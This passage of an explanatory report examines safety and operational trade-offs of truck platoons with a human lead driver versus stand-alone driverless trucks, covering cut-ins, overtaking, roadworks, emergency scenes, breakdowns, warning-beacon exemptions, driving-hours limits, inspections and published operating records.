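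Unnecessary braking is a risk too. About half of the British system's automatic collision-avoidance responses were clearly appropriate. Most of the rest occurred during lane changes and posed no danger, but in two cases the trucks braked hard enough to endanger traffic behind them.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), which uses recordings from Waymo's driverless cars, gives an example of how quickly a cut-in can become dangerous. A car started to change lanes 12 metres ahead of a Waymo vehicle. After 2.5 seconds, it was fully in the lane and 5 metres ahead, and the Waymo vehicle was closing on it at 4.4 metres per second. If neither had changed speed, they would have collided 1.1 seconds later.

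A truck in the Waymo vehicle's position that started slowing half a second later would need to brake at about 3.5 m/s² to avoid the car, which is possible on a dry road. If it started a full second later, it would need about 16 m/s², several times what its brakes can deliver. This is a single case involving cars, so it does not show how often drivers cut in this closely ahead of trucks. A stand-alone truck faces the same danger, but a close platoon leaves less room for a car that cuts in and puts another truck directly in front of that car.

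### Overtaking a platoon on a two-lane road

On a rural road with one lane in each direction, a platoon creates a hazard because drivers passing it must stay in the oncoming lane for longer. Song, Freyre and Soe (2026), in *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning with Existing Infrastructure*, modelled a car passing at 55 mph while the trucks travel at 45 mph, 20 metres apart. Each extra truck and its gap add 41 metres to the platoon's length. The car gains about 5 metres per second on the trucks, so each extra truck adds roughly 8.3 seconds to the pass.

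| Trucks | Time to overtake | Distance the car travels | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 s | 0.9 km | 1.9 km |
| 2 | 44 s | 1.1 km | 2.2 km |
| 5 | 69 s | 1.7 km | 3.4 km |
| 8 | 94 s | 2.3 km | 4.6 km |

The rows for two and five trucks come from adding the model's increase per truck. The clear road includes the distance an oncoming vehicle covers at 50 mph and a 160-metre safety margin. The times are long partly because the modelled driver leaves 66 metres between the car and the trucks both before pulling out and when returning to the lane. A driver who left smaller gaps would need less time. Song and colleagues did not test the model on real drivers passing platoons.

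A single follower adds a moderate eight seconds to the time a car needs to pass. A five-truck platoon like Pony.ai's "1+4" would nearly double the time, but Pony.ai's permits are for expressways, where cars can pass in another lane. The problem matters more on the remote northern and resource roads where supporters think a lead driver would be most useful, because many have only two lanes.

Two separately driven trucks can leave enough space for a car to pass one, return to its lane and wait before passing the other. The modelled driver would need a gap of about 137 metres to do this at their preferred distances. According to Song and colleagues, 20 US states set minimum gaps for platoons, ranging from 250 to 500 feet (76 to 152 metres). Gaps near the top of that range would let this driver pull in, but more vehicles would cut in and the platoon would save little fuel.

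The researchers then simulated traffic on 25 miles of US Highway 287 in Wyoming. They compared platoons of eight trucks with platoons whose size depended on the road, often limited to two trucks on the two-lane stretches. The limits cut severe delays by up to 150 seconds. But they increased simulated near-collisions from behind and during lane changes, because more, shorter platoons gave impatient drivers more chances to try to pass.

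To reduce this danger, the researchers designed a controller that opens a space inside the platoon for an overtaking car. In one simulation, the trucks took 31 seconds to open the space. That could be quick enough for a pass the system predicts early, but not for a driver who suddenly sees an oncoming vehicle. Even if the following truck braked at 2 m/s², adding 40 metres to the gap would take more than six seconds. In that time, the overtaking car and an oncoming vehicle would get nearly 300 metres closer to each other.

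A lead driver can help by slowing the whole platoon once a car has started to pass. If the platoon slows from 45 to 40 mph, a car travelling at 55 mph passes it at a relative speed of 15 mph instead of 10, which would shorten the pass considerably. The driver can also pull over where there is room for both trucks and let a queue go by. An automated truck travelling alone could do the same, and it would need less space to pull over.

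### Cones and a flagger

At roadworks, a lead driver may help most by recognising a closed road before the platoon enters it. Waymo's driverless cars failed to do this six times in April 2026, driving past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks on Phoenix freeways, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area then drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

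Waymo found that its software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It recalled 3,871 driving systems, began updating them on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The new software slows the car when it detects that the car may be in roadworks. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and make more use of remote assistance.

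The recall shows that a shared software fault can send several vehicles into the same kind of danger in one day, although these were cars and Aurora's or Kodiak's trucks would not necessarily make the same mistake. A lead driver who reads a closure sign can keep both trucks out, as two separate drivers could. A stand-alone truck could also avoid the closure if its map were up to date, but a map would not help with cones that workers had put out ten minutes earlier.

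Suppose the road is open, but a flagger waves traffic around the cones and onto the shoulder. The lead driver understands the gesture and follows it. The follower receives the lead truck's path over the link, but it also needs confirmation that the driver crossed the usual boundary deliberately, which Locomation's planned signal for leaving the route would provide. The follower still has to check for workers and displaced cones, since the lead trailer may have knocked a cone into the follower's path.

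The case is harder when the flagger lets the lead truck through and then turns the sign to "stop". The lead driver may not notice, and the follower has to obey the sign even though its leader is pulling away. At 15 mph, a truck braking at 4.5 m/s² stops in about five metres, so a follower that stops whenever it is unclear whether to proceed will usually be safe, but it may then remain stopped until someone tells it to move. A stand-alone truck would have the same difficulty, and one of Aurora's remote specialists could suggest what to do.

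The lead driver can sometimes prevent this by stopping beside the flagger and explaining that nobody is in the second truck. The flagger could then let both trucks through together. This arrangement is unnecessary when each truck has a driver.

### Debris, a crash or a sideswipe

Suppose a crashed car is blocking the lane ahead. The lead driver, travelling at 65 mph, notices it from 300 metres away and starts changing lanes two seconds later. The follower is then about 275 metres from the crash. If it needs five seconds to change lanes, it can wait about four and a half seconds for a space. If it stays in its lane, it has about six seconds before it must brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop in time.

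This is much better than following a driver who swerves at the last second. But the follower cannot infer from the lead truck's speed and position that the lane is blocked, because the driver could be changing lanes for many reasons. The developer would have to add a warning with the crash's location. The follower must then check whether a car beside it leaves enough room to change lanes, and start slowing early if it does not. A stand-alone truck with long-range sensors could make the same decision without a warning, and a second human driver could often see brake lights or smoke past the truck in front.

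Small debris is a worse problem for a close platoon. The lead truck may pass over a strip of tyre without touching it. If the follower detects the strip only when it emerges from under the trailer 12 metres ahead, the follower will hit it almost at once. The lead driver can send a warning if they spot the debris early, but not if they miss it or their truck knocks it somewhere new. A truck with a clear road ahead has more time to detect debris.

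Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* describes a vehicle drifting towards one of the company's trucks between Fort Worth and El Paso. The automated system detected the vehicle and planned to move onto the shoulder, but the vehicle kept coming at over 65 mph and hit the left side of the trailer. The system detected the collision immediately. The operator in the cab then took control, slowed down and pulled over.

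Aurora says that a truck with no operator would carry out the same response by itself while a remote specialist called the emergency services. In this case, the system detected the threat and recognised the impact, but the operator then took over, so we can't tell whether it would have stopped safely by itself. This is also a single incident that Aurora chose to publish.

If a vehicle hit a platoon's second trailer in the same way, the lead driver could do little during the impact. The follower would have to steady itself, choose a place to stop and alert the lead driver, who could then stop and call for help. If the vehicle hit the lead truck, the link could make the follower slow at once, but the follower would also have to avoid any wreckage and should not copy a lead truck that was sliding out of its lane.

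### Police officers and emergency vehicles

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that automated vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He said that such scenes were not rare "edge cases" and that a vehicle was a danger to the public if it could not deal with them safely.

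The letter names no company and does not mention trucks. The reported incidents mainly involve robotaxis. Axios (2026) reported that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. In June an officer had to move a Waymo car blocking crews on their way to a gas explosion, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the letter's real target.

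Robotaxis drive on city streets, where they probably meet emergency vehicles more often than trucks on interstates do, so their incidents are weak evidence of how often driverless trucks would obstruct responders. An obstruction by a truck could be worse, though, because a truck blocks more of the road and few police officers know how to drive one.

Hawkins (2024), in *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test*, reported that an independent evaluation found that Waymo's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals. But less than two years later, NHTSA complained about how driverless vehicles behaved at real emergencies. A system that recognises standard signals can still fail when smoke, parked fire engines and several people waving make the scene confusing.

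The lead driver can recognise an emergency scene from a distance, slow both trucks and turn off before reaching it. When an ambulance approaches from behind, the driver can pull over but has to find room for both trucks. With a 12-metre gap between the trucks, a driver who stops just beyond a junction may leave the follower blocking it. The link can carry a command to stop, but the follower needs its own sensors to keep the junction clear.

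An officer might wave the lead truck past a crash and then step out to stop traffic. The driverless follower must stop for the officer rather than follow the lead truck, even if that breaks up the platoon. The officer may expect eye contact from a driver and find an empty cab. If the officer then directs the truck into a field entrance or asks it to reverse, it may not understand. The lead driver could relay instructions by radio or walk back, but might already be several hundred metres away. If the trucks were driven separately, each would have a driver who could respond immediately.

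Morrison told Bloomberg News that responders do not bring "extra people to drive the vehicle off" (*NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026). But the lead driver in a platoon could move the follower, provided the follower's cab has working controls.

NHTSA promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions, but it set no date for completing them. Some coverage wrongly treated the end of July as a deadline for fixing the problem. NHTSA also said it would use its enforcement powers against developers that left significant safety concerns unaddressed. As of 15 July, it had not opened a formal investigation into the obstruction of responders, according to Axios.

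NHTSA is also developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Morrison wants to finish the new requirements, including tests of how vehicles behave on the road, before President Trump's term ends. Separately, Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the agency began investigating in November whether Waymo's cars were still passing school buses' stop signs after a 2025 software recall.

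A useful test for a platoon would have an officer wave the lead truck through and then stop the follower. If the officer waved both trucks through, the follower could pass the test by copying the leader and ignoring the officer.

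## Breakdowns, refuelling and inspections

A driverless truck with a burst tyre may stand beside the highway for hours while somebody warns other traffic, deals with the police and changes the wheel, whereas one stopped by a police officer can usually move again within minutes. Having a driver nearby should be a clear advantage of a platoon in a breakdown, but how much the driver can do depends on which truck fails and where the driver ends up.

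### A burst tyre with nobody aboard

A typical American tractor-trailer has 18 tyres. If one of the two steering tyres bursts, the truck pulls hard to that side and the automated system has to correct at once. Most of the others run in pairs, so when one goes flat, the other takes the load and the truck may handle almost normally. Pressure sensors can report the loss, but tractors often pull trailers that belong to other companies, some of which have no sensors. A truck can drag a flat trailer tyre for miles until the tyre sheds its tread or catches fire. A driver might notice smoke in the mirror, but a driverless truck needs rear-facing cameras and software that can recognise it.

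The system then has to choose where to stop. If a steering tyre bursts, it should leave the traffic lane as soon as it safely can. If one tyre in a pair goes flat, driving slowly to an exit may be better than stopping on a narrow shoulder. At 30 mph, the truck takes four minutes to reach an exit two miles away, with its hazard lights on and faster traffic coming up behind it. Aurora's mapped pullover spots on frontage roads make this choice easier, but only on routes the company has surveyed.

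Once the truck has stopped, its hazard lights and warning beacons should turn on automatically, and a remote specialist can call the police and a repair service. An officer who arrives first will want to know what the truck is carrying and whether it might move. California's rules require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to let officials clear automated vehicles from emergency zones, according to The Verge's *California OKs heavy-duty self-driving trucks*. The call helps only if the officer can find the number and the person who answers can keep the truck from moving.

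Removing the driver leaves one fewer person on the shoulder, but the mechanic, who spends the longest there, still has to work beside traffic. Before the truck sets off again, the mechanic has to confirm the repair and move clear, and the system has to check its sensors, brakes and tyres. The truck then has to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill, which can take more than a minute when it is loaded. A human driver also has to make this slow merge, but can talk to the mechanic and inspect the wheel before leaving.

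### The dispute over warning triangles

For years, US rules assumed that someone would be with a stopped truck to warn traffic. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) explains that a driver who stops on the road or shoulder, other than for ordinary traffic, must switch on the hazard lights and put out warning devices within ten minutes. The devices are three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (burning flares). On a two-way road, one triangle goes about 100 feet (40 paces) behind the truck and another the same distance ahead, according to Land Line, the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA). On a divided highway, drivers place triangles about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. Near a curve or the top of a hill, they may have to walk up to 500 feet back.

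A truck with nobody aboard cannot comply, so Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck-safety regulator, for an exemption that would let them use flashing amber lights on the cab instead. They wanted the exemption to cover any "similarly situated" company running Level 4 trucks, and any arrangement of lights that worked about as well.

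Of the 51 public comments the agency received on the request, 25 were generally in favour, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. The supporters included truck makers and developers, but also a national police organisation and the Institute for Safer Trucking, which pointed to the danger drivers face when they put out warning triangles. Waabi, a developer with an interest in the outcome, called the task "extremely dangerous", especially at night or in severe weather. OOIDA, several unions and a coalition of truck-safety groups thought the evidence was insufficient.

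FMCSA refused the request in December 2024 (*Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, 2024). The applicants had relied on two studies, and the agency found serious weaknesses in both. In the first, which Waymo sponsored, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track. On a curve in daylight, all 12 drivers who passed warning triangles detected and recognised the truck, but only 9 of the 12 who passed beacons did. If the device had made no difference, there would still have been about a one-in-nine chance that all three misses fell in the beacon group, so the result is weak evidence that beacons are worse. But the applicants had to show that beacons are as good as triangles, and the result is no evidence of that.

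Aurora ran the second study itself. It parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. It tested each device for eight minutes at a time on a straight stretch, two curves and a hilltop, by day and by night, so the beacons were tested for 64 minutes in total. Slightly more motorists responded to the beacons overall, but the triangles did better in five of the eight situations. Neither study included a truck with no warning device, so it is unclear whether motorists slowed or moved over because of the devices or simply because they saw a large stopped truck.

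FMCSA also objected to where the lights were. A triangle warns traffic from behind the trailer, whereas the beacons are on the cab. On an interstate, the farthest triangle stands about 61 metres behind the trailer, and the beacons are perhaps 17 metres ahead of its rear doors. To give the same warning, the beacons have to be visible from about 78 metres farther away, a distance a motorist covers in about 2.7 seconds at 65 mph. That should be easy on a straight road at night, since the beacons produce their own light and a triangle only reflects headlights. A brighter light may not help on a sharp bend or behind a trailer taller than the cab.

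The application was also vague. It did not specify the height or number of the lights, name the other companies that would use them or explain how the lights would keep working through an electrical fault. In both studies, people had apparently switched on the lights, so the results did not show that an automated truck would switch them on in time. The agency invited the companies to reapply with a narrower request.

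Aurora began a legal challenge in January 2025. It ended the challenge that October, when the Department of Transportation let it use the beacons under a temporary waiver, according to Aurora's *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025). FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) lasted three months. The agency reissued it three times, the last time until 9 October 2026. Other operators of Level 4 trucks could use the waiver once they certified that they met its terms, and Kodiak did so.

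In April 2026 FMCSA published Aurora's application for a five-year exemption. Aurora reported that 34 trucks had used the beacons during the first waiver and had driven over 500,000 miles. The lights had flashed for nearly ten hours in total, with no faults, and no truck had been in a collision while stopped with them on. FMCSA had received no crash reports under the waivers from any company. Ten hours is very little time to observe a rare kind of crash. Aurora also submitted the same two studies that the agency had found inadequate in 2024.

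OOIDA and hundreds of individual truckers opposed the application, as Land Line's *Hundreds of truckers speak out against driverless truck exemption* (2026) reported in June. FMCSA granted it anyway, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported on 8 October in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*. The exemption runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031 and covers Aurora and other companies that have equivalent Level 4 trucks and notify the agency, according to Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*.

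| FMCSA's objection in 2024 | How the later terms deal with it |
|---|---|
| The design of the lights was too loose | Amber lights on both sides and the front of the cab, at least 100 inches up under the 2025 waiver |
| Nobody had shown that an automated truck would switch them on in time | They must start within ten minutes under the waiver, and within five under the exemption |
| An electrical fault could put them out | They need more than one power source |
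| The agency could not monitor their use | Companies must report relevant crashes within five days, and file regular reports on use |
| A light on the cab may be hidden by a curve, a hill or the trailer | The lights are still on the cab |

FMCSA concluded from Aurora's studies and test data, together with the new controls, that the beacons would be at least as safe as triangles. The controls answer many of the agency's earlier complaints, but shortening the deadline from ten minutes to five does not help approaching drivers who cannot see the beacons around a bend. FMCSA also cited the benefit to truck drivers of not having to leave the cab. It had declined to count that benefit in 2024, because the applicants wanted the exemption for trucks that had no driver or carried one only for testing. Aurora's new version also covered Level 4 trucks with a human driver.

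Lights on the back of the trailer would solve part of the problem. In May 2026 FMCSA allowed carriers to add flashing amber lamps to the rear of trucks, according to PRIA's *Trucks Get Green Light for Flashing Amber Brake Lights* (2026). These lamps flash for up to four seconds when the driver brakes and do not warn traffic about a parked truck. A developer could ask for permission to use similar lamps that keep flashing, but it would have to equip every trailer that its trucks might pull. That is probably one reason the companies chose to put lights on the cab.

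The October decision removes a legal advantage that platoons had over stand-alone driverless trucks, which had nobody to put out the triangles the old rule required. A Level 4 follower should now be able to use beacons too, if its operator notifies FMCSA and meets the terms. A lead truck qualifies only if it has a Level 4 system, whether or not a person is aboard. The driver of an ordinary or Level 2 lead truck must still put out triangles.

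### When the follower breaks down

Suppose two trucks are travelling 12 metres apart at 65 mph when one of the follower's tyres bursts. The follower moves onto the shoulder and slows at 1.5 m/s², stopping in about 280 metres. The link alerts the lead driver, who takes five seconds to check the shoulder and then slows at the same rate. The lead truck stops about 157 metres ahead of the follower.

To put out triangles for the follower, the driver would have to walk past the lead trailer, along the gap between the trucks, past the follower and on to the spot for the farthest triangle. The walk would be about 260 metres and take three minutes at an ordinary pace, with traffic passing at full speed. If a bridge or a closed shoulder delayed the lead driver's stop by 30 seconds instead of five, the walk would be nearly a kilometre and take almost 12 minutes, so the driver would have missed the ten-minute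 deadline under the old rule.

If the follower's beacons work, the driver should normally stay off the shoulder. Few drivers can replace a truck tyre alone, and a remote specialist can look through the follower's cameras and call a mechanic. The driver could check for smoke or a fuel leak, but would arrive several minutes after the danger began. The best reason to go back is that the follower has stopped just beyond a blind bend, where its beacons are least effective. Even then, the driver should go only if they can walk behind the barrier or well clear of the traffic.

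It may be better for the lead truck not to stop on the shoulder, because passing traffic could hit it too. If the lead truck has no Level 4 system, it would also need warning triangles, although the broken-down truck does not. The driver could instead continue to the next exit, park and speak to the police and the mechanic by phone. But the driver would then be doing much the same job as one of Aurora's remote specialists, with a worse view of the broken-down truck.

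Resuming the trip after a repair is harder. A stand-alone driverless truck can pull out and continue. A follower that can drive only behind a leader needs the lead truck to turn round, come back along the highway and stop in front of it on the shoulder so the two can pull out together. Alternatively, someone with a commercial licence could drive the follower to the next exit, if such a person is there and the cab still has the necessary controls. Lu and colleagues' proposal, in which followers eventually learn to drive alone, would solve this problem, but followers would still need help in the early years.

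### When the lead truck breaks down

If the tyre bursts on the lead truck, the driver is already there to inspect the damage, warn traffic and talk to the police, as the driver of an ordinary truck would. The difficulty is with the undamaged truck behind, which has lost its leader and may have to steer around strips of rubber as it slows.

A follower that can drive by itself in those conditions could go on to the next exit or finish the trip, but otherwise it has to stop too. Parking behind the lead truck may seem helpful, because the follower's beacons would warn traffic and its bulk would shield the driver. Fire crews often park an engine behind a crash for the same reasons.

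The distance between the trucks matters, however. Suppose another truck of equal weight hits the parked follower at 65 mph and the two slide together with their wheels locked. On a dry road they would slide about 18 metres, so a follower parked 12 metres behind the lead truck would hit that truck and anyone standing between them. On a slippery wet road they would slide about 36 metres.

Stopping 50 metres back would be safer but would interfere with the warning triangles. The follower would hide the triangle 100 feet behind the lead truck from approaching traffic, and would be parked over the spot for the one at 200 feet. The driver would have to walk past the follower and set out the triangles behind it, or rely on its beacons. A developer needs to settle this in advance, because the follower will have chosen where to stop before the driver leaves the cab.

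The driver of a broken-down lead truck could also move to the follower and drive it to safety. This spares one load a long delay and takes one truck off the shoulder, but it leaves the lead truck unattended. Unless that truck also has a Level 4 system and beacons, its only warnings to traffic would be its hazard lights and triangles. If the driver is hurt, nobody at the scene can do any of this and the follower has to call for help, so a platoon company still needs remote staff.

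Keeping trucks together can also increase the number stopped beside the road. In a hypothetical example, each truck has a 1% chance of breaking down on a trip, so two trucks would have two breakdowns over 100 trips. That would leave two trucks on the shoulder if they travelled separately, but four if they travelled as a platoon and both stopped each time. A five-truck platoon would have five breakdowns and could leave 25 trucks there. The total falls sharply if the working trucks can carry on, so a follower's ability to drive alone for a few miles may improve safety in a breakdown more than a person in the lead truck who can walk back to it.

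### Fuel and snow chains

A driverless truck cannot fill its own tank at an ordinary pump. Developers can avoid this problem by running trucks between hubs, where staff fuel them, check them and attach the next trailer. Human drivers can collect the trailers from the hubs and take them through city streets to customers. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that follows the industry, says developers continue to focus on this hub-to-hub pattern.

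The spacing of the hubs depends partly on fuel. At 6.5 miles per gallon, a truck uses about 154 gallons in 1,000 miles. Many long-haul tractors carry 200 gallons or more, so they can cover that distance without refuelling and have fuel left for detours and delays. On a longer route, or with smaller tanks, the company has to arrange for somebody to meet the truck and refuel it. It also has to approve the truck to drive from the highway to the pump, among parked vehicles and pedestrians.

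A lead driver can fuel both trucks at any truck stop. But pumps are laid out for one truck per lane, so the driver needs two free lanes, or has to fill the lead truck, park it and then bring the follower to the pump. If the follower's automation cannot navigate a crowded forecourt, the driver has to drive it manually. Refuelling this way is slow but practical, and it lets a platoon serve routes without hubs, which are likely to include the remote northern roads where supporters most want to use platoons.

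Fitting snow chains is a stronger example of a job that needs hands. Some mountain states require trucks to fit chains in winter, and the trade magazine CCJ describes these laws, from Siskiyou Summit to the Rockies, as a problem that AI has not yet solved. A lead driver could chain both trucks before a pass and remove the chains afterward. This is also one of the few ways a person can give a follower more grip. The follower's software would still have to account for how chains change braking and steering, and the driver would spend twice as long working beside the road. If enough driverless trucks used a pass, a company could instead station a crew there to fit their chains.

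### What driving-hours limits do to a platoon

US rules generally let a truck driver drive for up to 11 hours after ten hours off duty, and all of that driving must fall within 14 hours of starting work. These limits don't apply to an automated driving system, which is one of the main commercial attractions of driverless trucks.

Aurora's run from Fort Worth to Phoenix, just over 1,000 miles, takes more than 15 hours of continuous driving, according to Husch Blackwell. A driver travelling alone would have to rest for ten hours after driving for 11, and would also need the half-hour break that the rules require after eight hours of driving, so the trip would take about 25.5 hours. Aurora says it aims to cut a single driver's transit time by half. On these figures the saving is closer to 40%, though a driver who lost time to traffic or to finding a parking space would take longer.

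A platoon with one lead driver has to stop when that driver does. The table uses a driving time of exactly 15 hours and leaves out fuelling.

| How two loads travel | Drivers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Two stand-alone driverless trucks | None | 15 hours |
| Two trucks with one driver each | Two | 25.5 hours |
| Platoon with one lead driver | One | 25.5 hours |
| Platoon with two people taking turns in front | Two | 15 hours |
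| Platoon that changes its lead driver at El Paso | Two, each for part of the trip | 15 hours plus the changeover |

Two drivers taking turns in the lead truck could keep pace with driverless trucks, but a two-truck platoon would then need as many drivers as two ordinary trucks. With four followers, the platoon would need three fewer drivers than five ordinary trucks. Changing drivers at El Paso, roughly 600 miles from Fort Worth, looks better because each driver works one legal shift and both trucks keep moving. The company would need a driver ready when the platoon arrives, and return loads for its drivers to haul home.

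The 14-hour limit leaves the lead driver three hours for everything except driving. If each truck takes 30 minutes to inspect before departure and 20 minutes to fuel, two trucks use 100 minutes and leave 80 spare. If the driver then waits three hours while a mechanic repairs the follower, the platoon loses 100 minutes of driving, or about 108 miles at 65 mph. With five trucks, inspection and fuelling would take 250 minutes, leaving less than ten hours to drive even without a breakdown. Staff at a hub could do most of this work, but the platoon would then depend on hubs much as stand-alone trucks do.

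FMCSA is preparing a trial in which about 256 drivers could pause the 14-hour period for up to three hours at cargo stops, according to PRIA. A similar pause during a repair would help a platoon recover its lost driving time. But the lead driver could then be driving up to 17 hours after starting work, possibly after a stressful wait beside a highway. FMCSA's planned 17-hour simulator sessions at Virginia Tech may produce some evidence on how drivers cope with such a long day.

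A tired lead driver puts both trucks at risk, and a company under pressure to deliver two loads may be more reluctant to let the driver stop early. Fixed driver changes at hubs would reduce that pressure better than letting each driver decide when to rest.

### Inspections before departure and on the road

Before setting off, a US truck driver must be satisfied that the truck is in safe working order. In practice, the driver walks round it to check the tyres, lights, brakes, coupling and load. On the road, the driver may feel a vibration, smell a hot brake or hear air leaking. A lead driver can do the walk-round for both trucks but gets those later warnings from the follower only through its sensors. At a fuel stop, the lead driver can touch the follower's wheel hubs or look underneath its trailer, whereas a stand-alone driverless truck has nobody to do this until it reaches a freight hub.

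Loads can also shift, so drivers generally have to check that the cargo is secure within the first 50 miles and again at least every 150 miles or three hours, unless the trailer is sealed or the load is impractical to inspect. The exception for sealed trailers is one reason sealed box trailers suit driverless trucks. A platoon could carry open loads of steel or timber more easily, because the lead driver can stop and tighten the straps on both trailers. A 1,000-mile trip would require about seven stops, each using some of the driver's 14 hours.

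The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which sets the standards that truck inspectors use across North America, has designed an enhanced inspection for driverless trucks. Staff trained by the alliance inspect the truck before it leaves and at set intervals during longer trips. The truck can leave only if they find no defects. On the road, it sends officers an electronic message that it has passed the inspection, that its automated system is working and that it is within its operating conditions. Officers would then normally stop it only if they saw an immediate danger, or after a crash.

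This inspection should catch more faults before departure than a driver's hurried walk-round. But the inspectors may work for the company whose trucks they approve, and the electronic message will not include a fault that neither they nor the sensors have found. Random roadside checks provide independent evidence, so letting driverless trucks skip most of them makes outside audits of the company's inspections more important.

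Kodiak has been working in 2026 with PrePass, whose electronic service tells approved trucks whether to pass a weigh station or pull in. Without a human driver to take the ramp and follow the signs, a truck needs the signal in a form its software can act on, and it must be able to drive through the station and stop where an inspector wants it. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026) reports that at the end of October, Kodiak had an agreement for 75 trucks and a new freight lane in Texas, but its driverless highway launch was still planned. Kodiak had therefore not yet tested these arrangements in regular highway service with empty cabs.

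Inspectors could give each truck in a platoon different instructions. If an inspector calls in the lead truck but lets the follower pass, the follower either loses its leader or has to come in as well. If the inspector wants only the follower, the lead driver has to take both trucks off the highway. Federal rules may eventually cover such cases. The Department of Transportation's September strategy includes plans for driverless-truck regulations and freight corridors that cross state lines, according to *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026).

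A full roadside inspection usually needs somebody in the cab to press the brake pedal, turn on the lights and release the parking brake while the inspector looks underneath. A driverless truck travelling alone has to do this through its software or wait for a technician. In a platoon, the lead driver can do it for the follower once the inspector has finished with the front truck, provided the follower's cab has working controls.

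## What the operating records show

No developer appears to have published a long record of platoons running with nobody in the following trucks. Such a record could settle much of the argument about lead drivers. KargoBot and Pony.ai report large total distances but don't say how much of that distance was driven with the following cabs empty. Aurora's stand-alone trucks drove most of their "driverless" miles with an observer in the driver's seat.

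| Operation | People in the cabs | Roads and weather | Distance | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KargoBot convoys | Driver in the lead truck; followers not stated | Northern China, mainly Inner Mongolia; weather not stated | 20 million km by May 2025 | No count given |
| Pony.ai platoons, 2026 permits | Safety operator in the lead truck; no driver in the followers | Expressways between Beijing and Tianjin; weather not stated | Not given | No count given |
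| Japan's 2021 demonstration | Driver in the lead truck; safety officer in each follower's passenger seat | Shin-Tomei Expressway | Demonstration only | No rate possible |
| Kratos, June 2026 | Driver in the lead truck; safety driver in the follower | US highways | One delivery job | No rate possible |
| Aurora, to June 2026 | Observer in the driver's seat for nearly all of it | Texas and Arizona highways; rain, fog and heavy wind only from January 2026 | Nearly 440,000 miles | None that Aurora attributes to its system |

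### Platoons in China, Japan and the United States

KargoBot claims by far the greatest distance. In December 2024 it announced that its convoys had passed 15 million kilometres and that its Level 4 trucks had carried 100 million tonne-kilometres of bulk cargo, according to Gasgoo's *KargoBot sets up innovation R&D headquarters in Ordos, Inner Mongolia* (2024). (A tonne-kilometre is one tonne moved one kilometre.) Five months later the totals were 20 million kilometres and 200 million tonne-kilometres, according to China Daily's *Experts eye future of autonomous trunking logistics* (2025). That article describes part of the freight total as "safe operational validation" but gives no crash count.

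The distance and freight totals seem to cover different things. Dividing the 2024 figures gives an average load of under seven tonnes, although a loaded bulk truck can carry about 30. Empty return trips would bring the average down to about 15, and counting the lead truck's distance but not its load would lower it further. If the total does include the lead trucks' distance, the followers, with or without people in them, drove well under 15 million kilometres.

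KargoBot also advertises labour savings of up to 83%. This is probably what a six-truck convoy could save with a driver only in the lead truck, since it would need one driver instead of six. In about January 2025, the company won approval to test "driverless" followers on expressways around Beijing, but with safety personnel aboard, according to Gasgoo's *KargoBot greenlighted for truck platooning test with driverless follow vehicles in Beijing*. Gasgoo presented this as a step towards fully unmanned operation. The approval came weeks after the 15-million-kilometre announcement, so people probably rode in many of the followers that produced that total, though the rules in Inner Mongolia may have differed.

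Pony.ai received permission in January 2025 to test unmanned followers behind a manned lead truck on the Beijing–Tianjin–Tanggu expressway, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firm launches expressway unmanned truck platoon self-driving testing* (2025). By then, its trucks had driven more than 45,000 kilometres autonomously on the route and delivered nearly 500 standard containers. Those trips came before the permission, so they provide little evidence about unmanned followers.

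Pony.ai's overall totals are no more helpful. Xinhua reported 5 million kilometres of road testing and 860 million tonne-kilometres of freight by the end of 2024. At 30 tonnes a truck, that freight would require about 29 million kilometres of driving, nearly six times the testing distance, so human drivers presumably moved most of it. AAP reported that the freight total had passed 1 billion tonne-kilometres by November 2025, when the company had around 200 trucks.

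In April 2026, Pony.ai announced permits for following trucks to run "without a human driver in the cab", according to the company's release, carried by AAP. That wording would still allow an observer in the passenger seat. The release gives no distance driven or crash count for these platoons, so their safety record is unknown even if every following cab is empty.

In Japan's 2021 demonstration, the followers' driver's seats were empty, but safety officers sat in the passenger seats, so it did not test what happens when a follower has to manage alone. Kratos's American trials were even further from testing this, because someone sat in the follower's driver's seat. The Japanese demonstration was also far too short to measure a crash rate.

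### Why Peloton and Locomation closed

Peloton and Locomation might have produced the missing record if they had lasted longer. Peloton closed in 2021, and Locomation ran into money troubles in 2023. Neither event followed a known crash, and the economics of platooning are a more likely cause.

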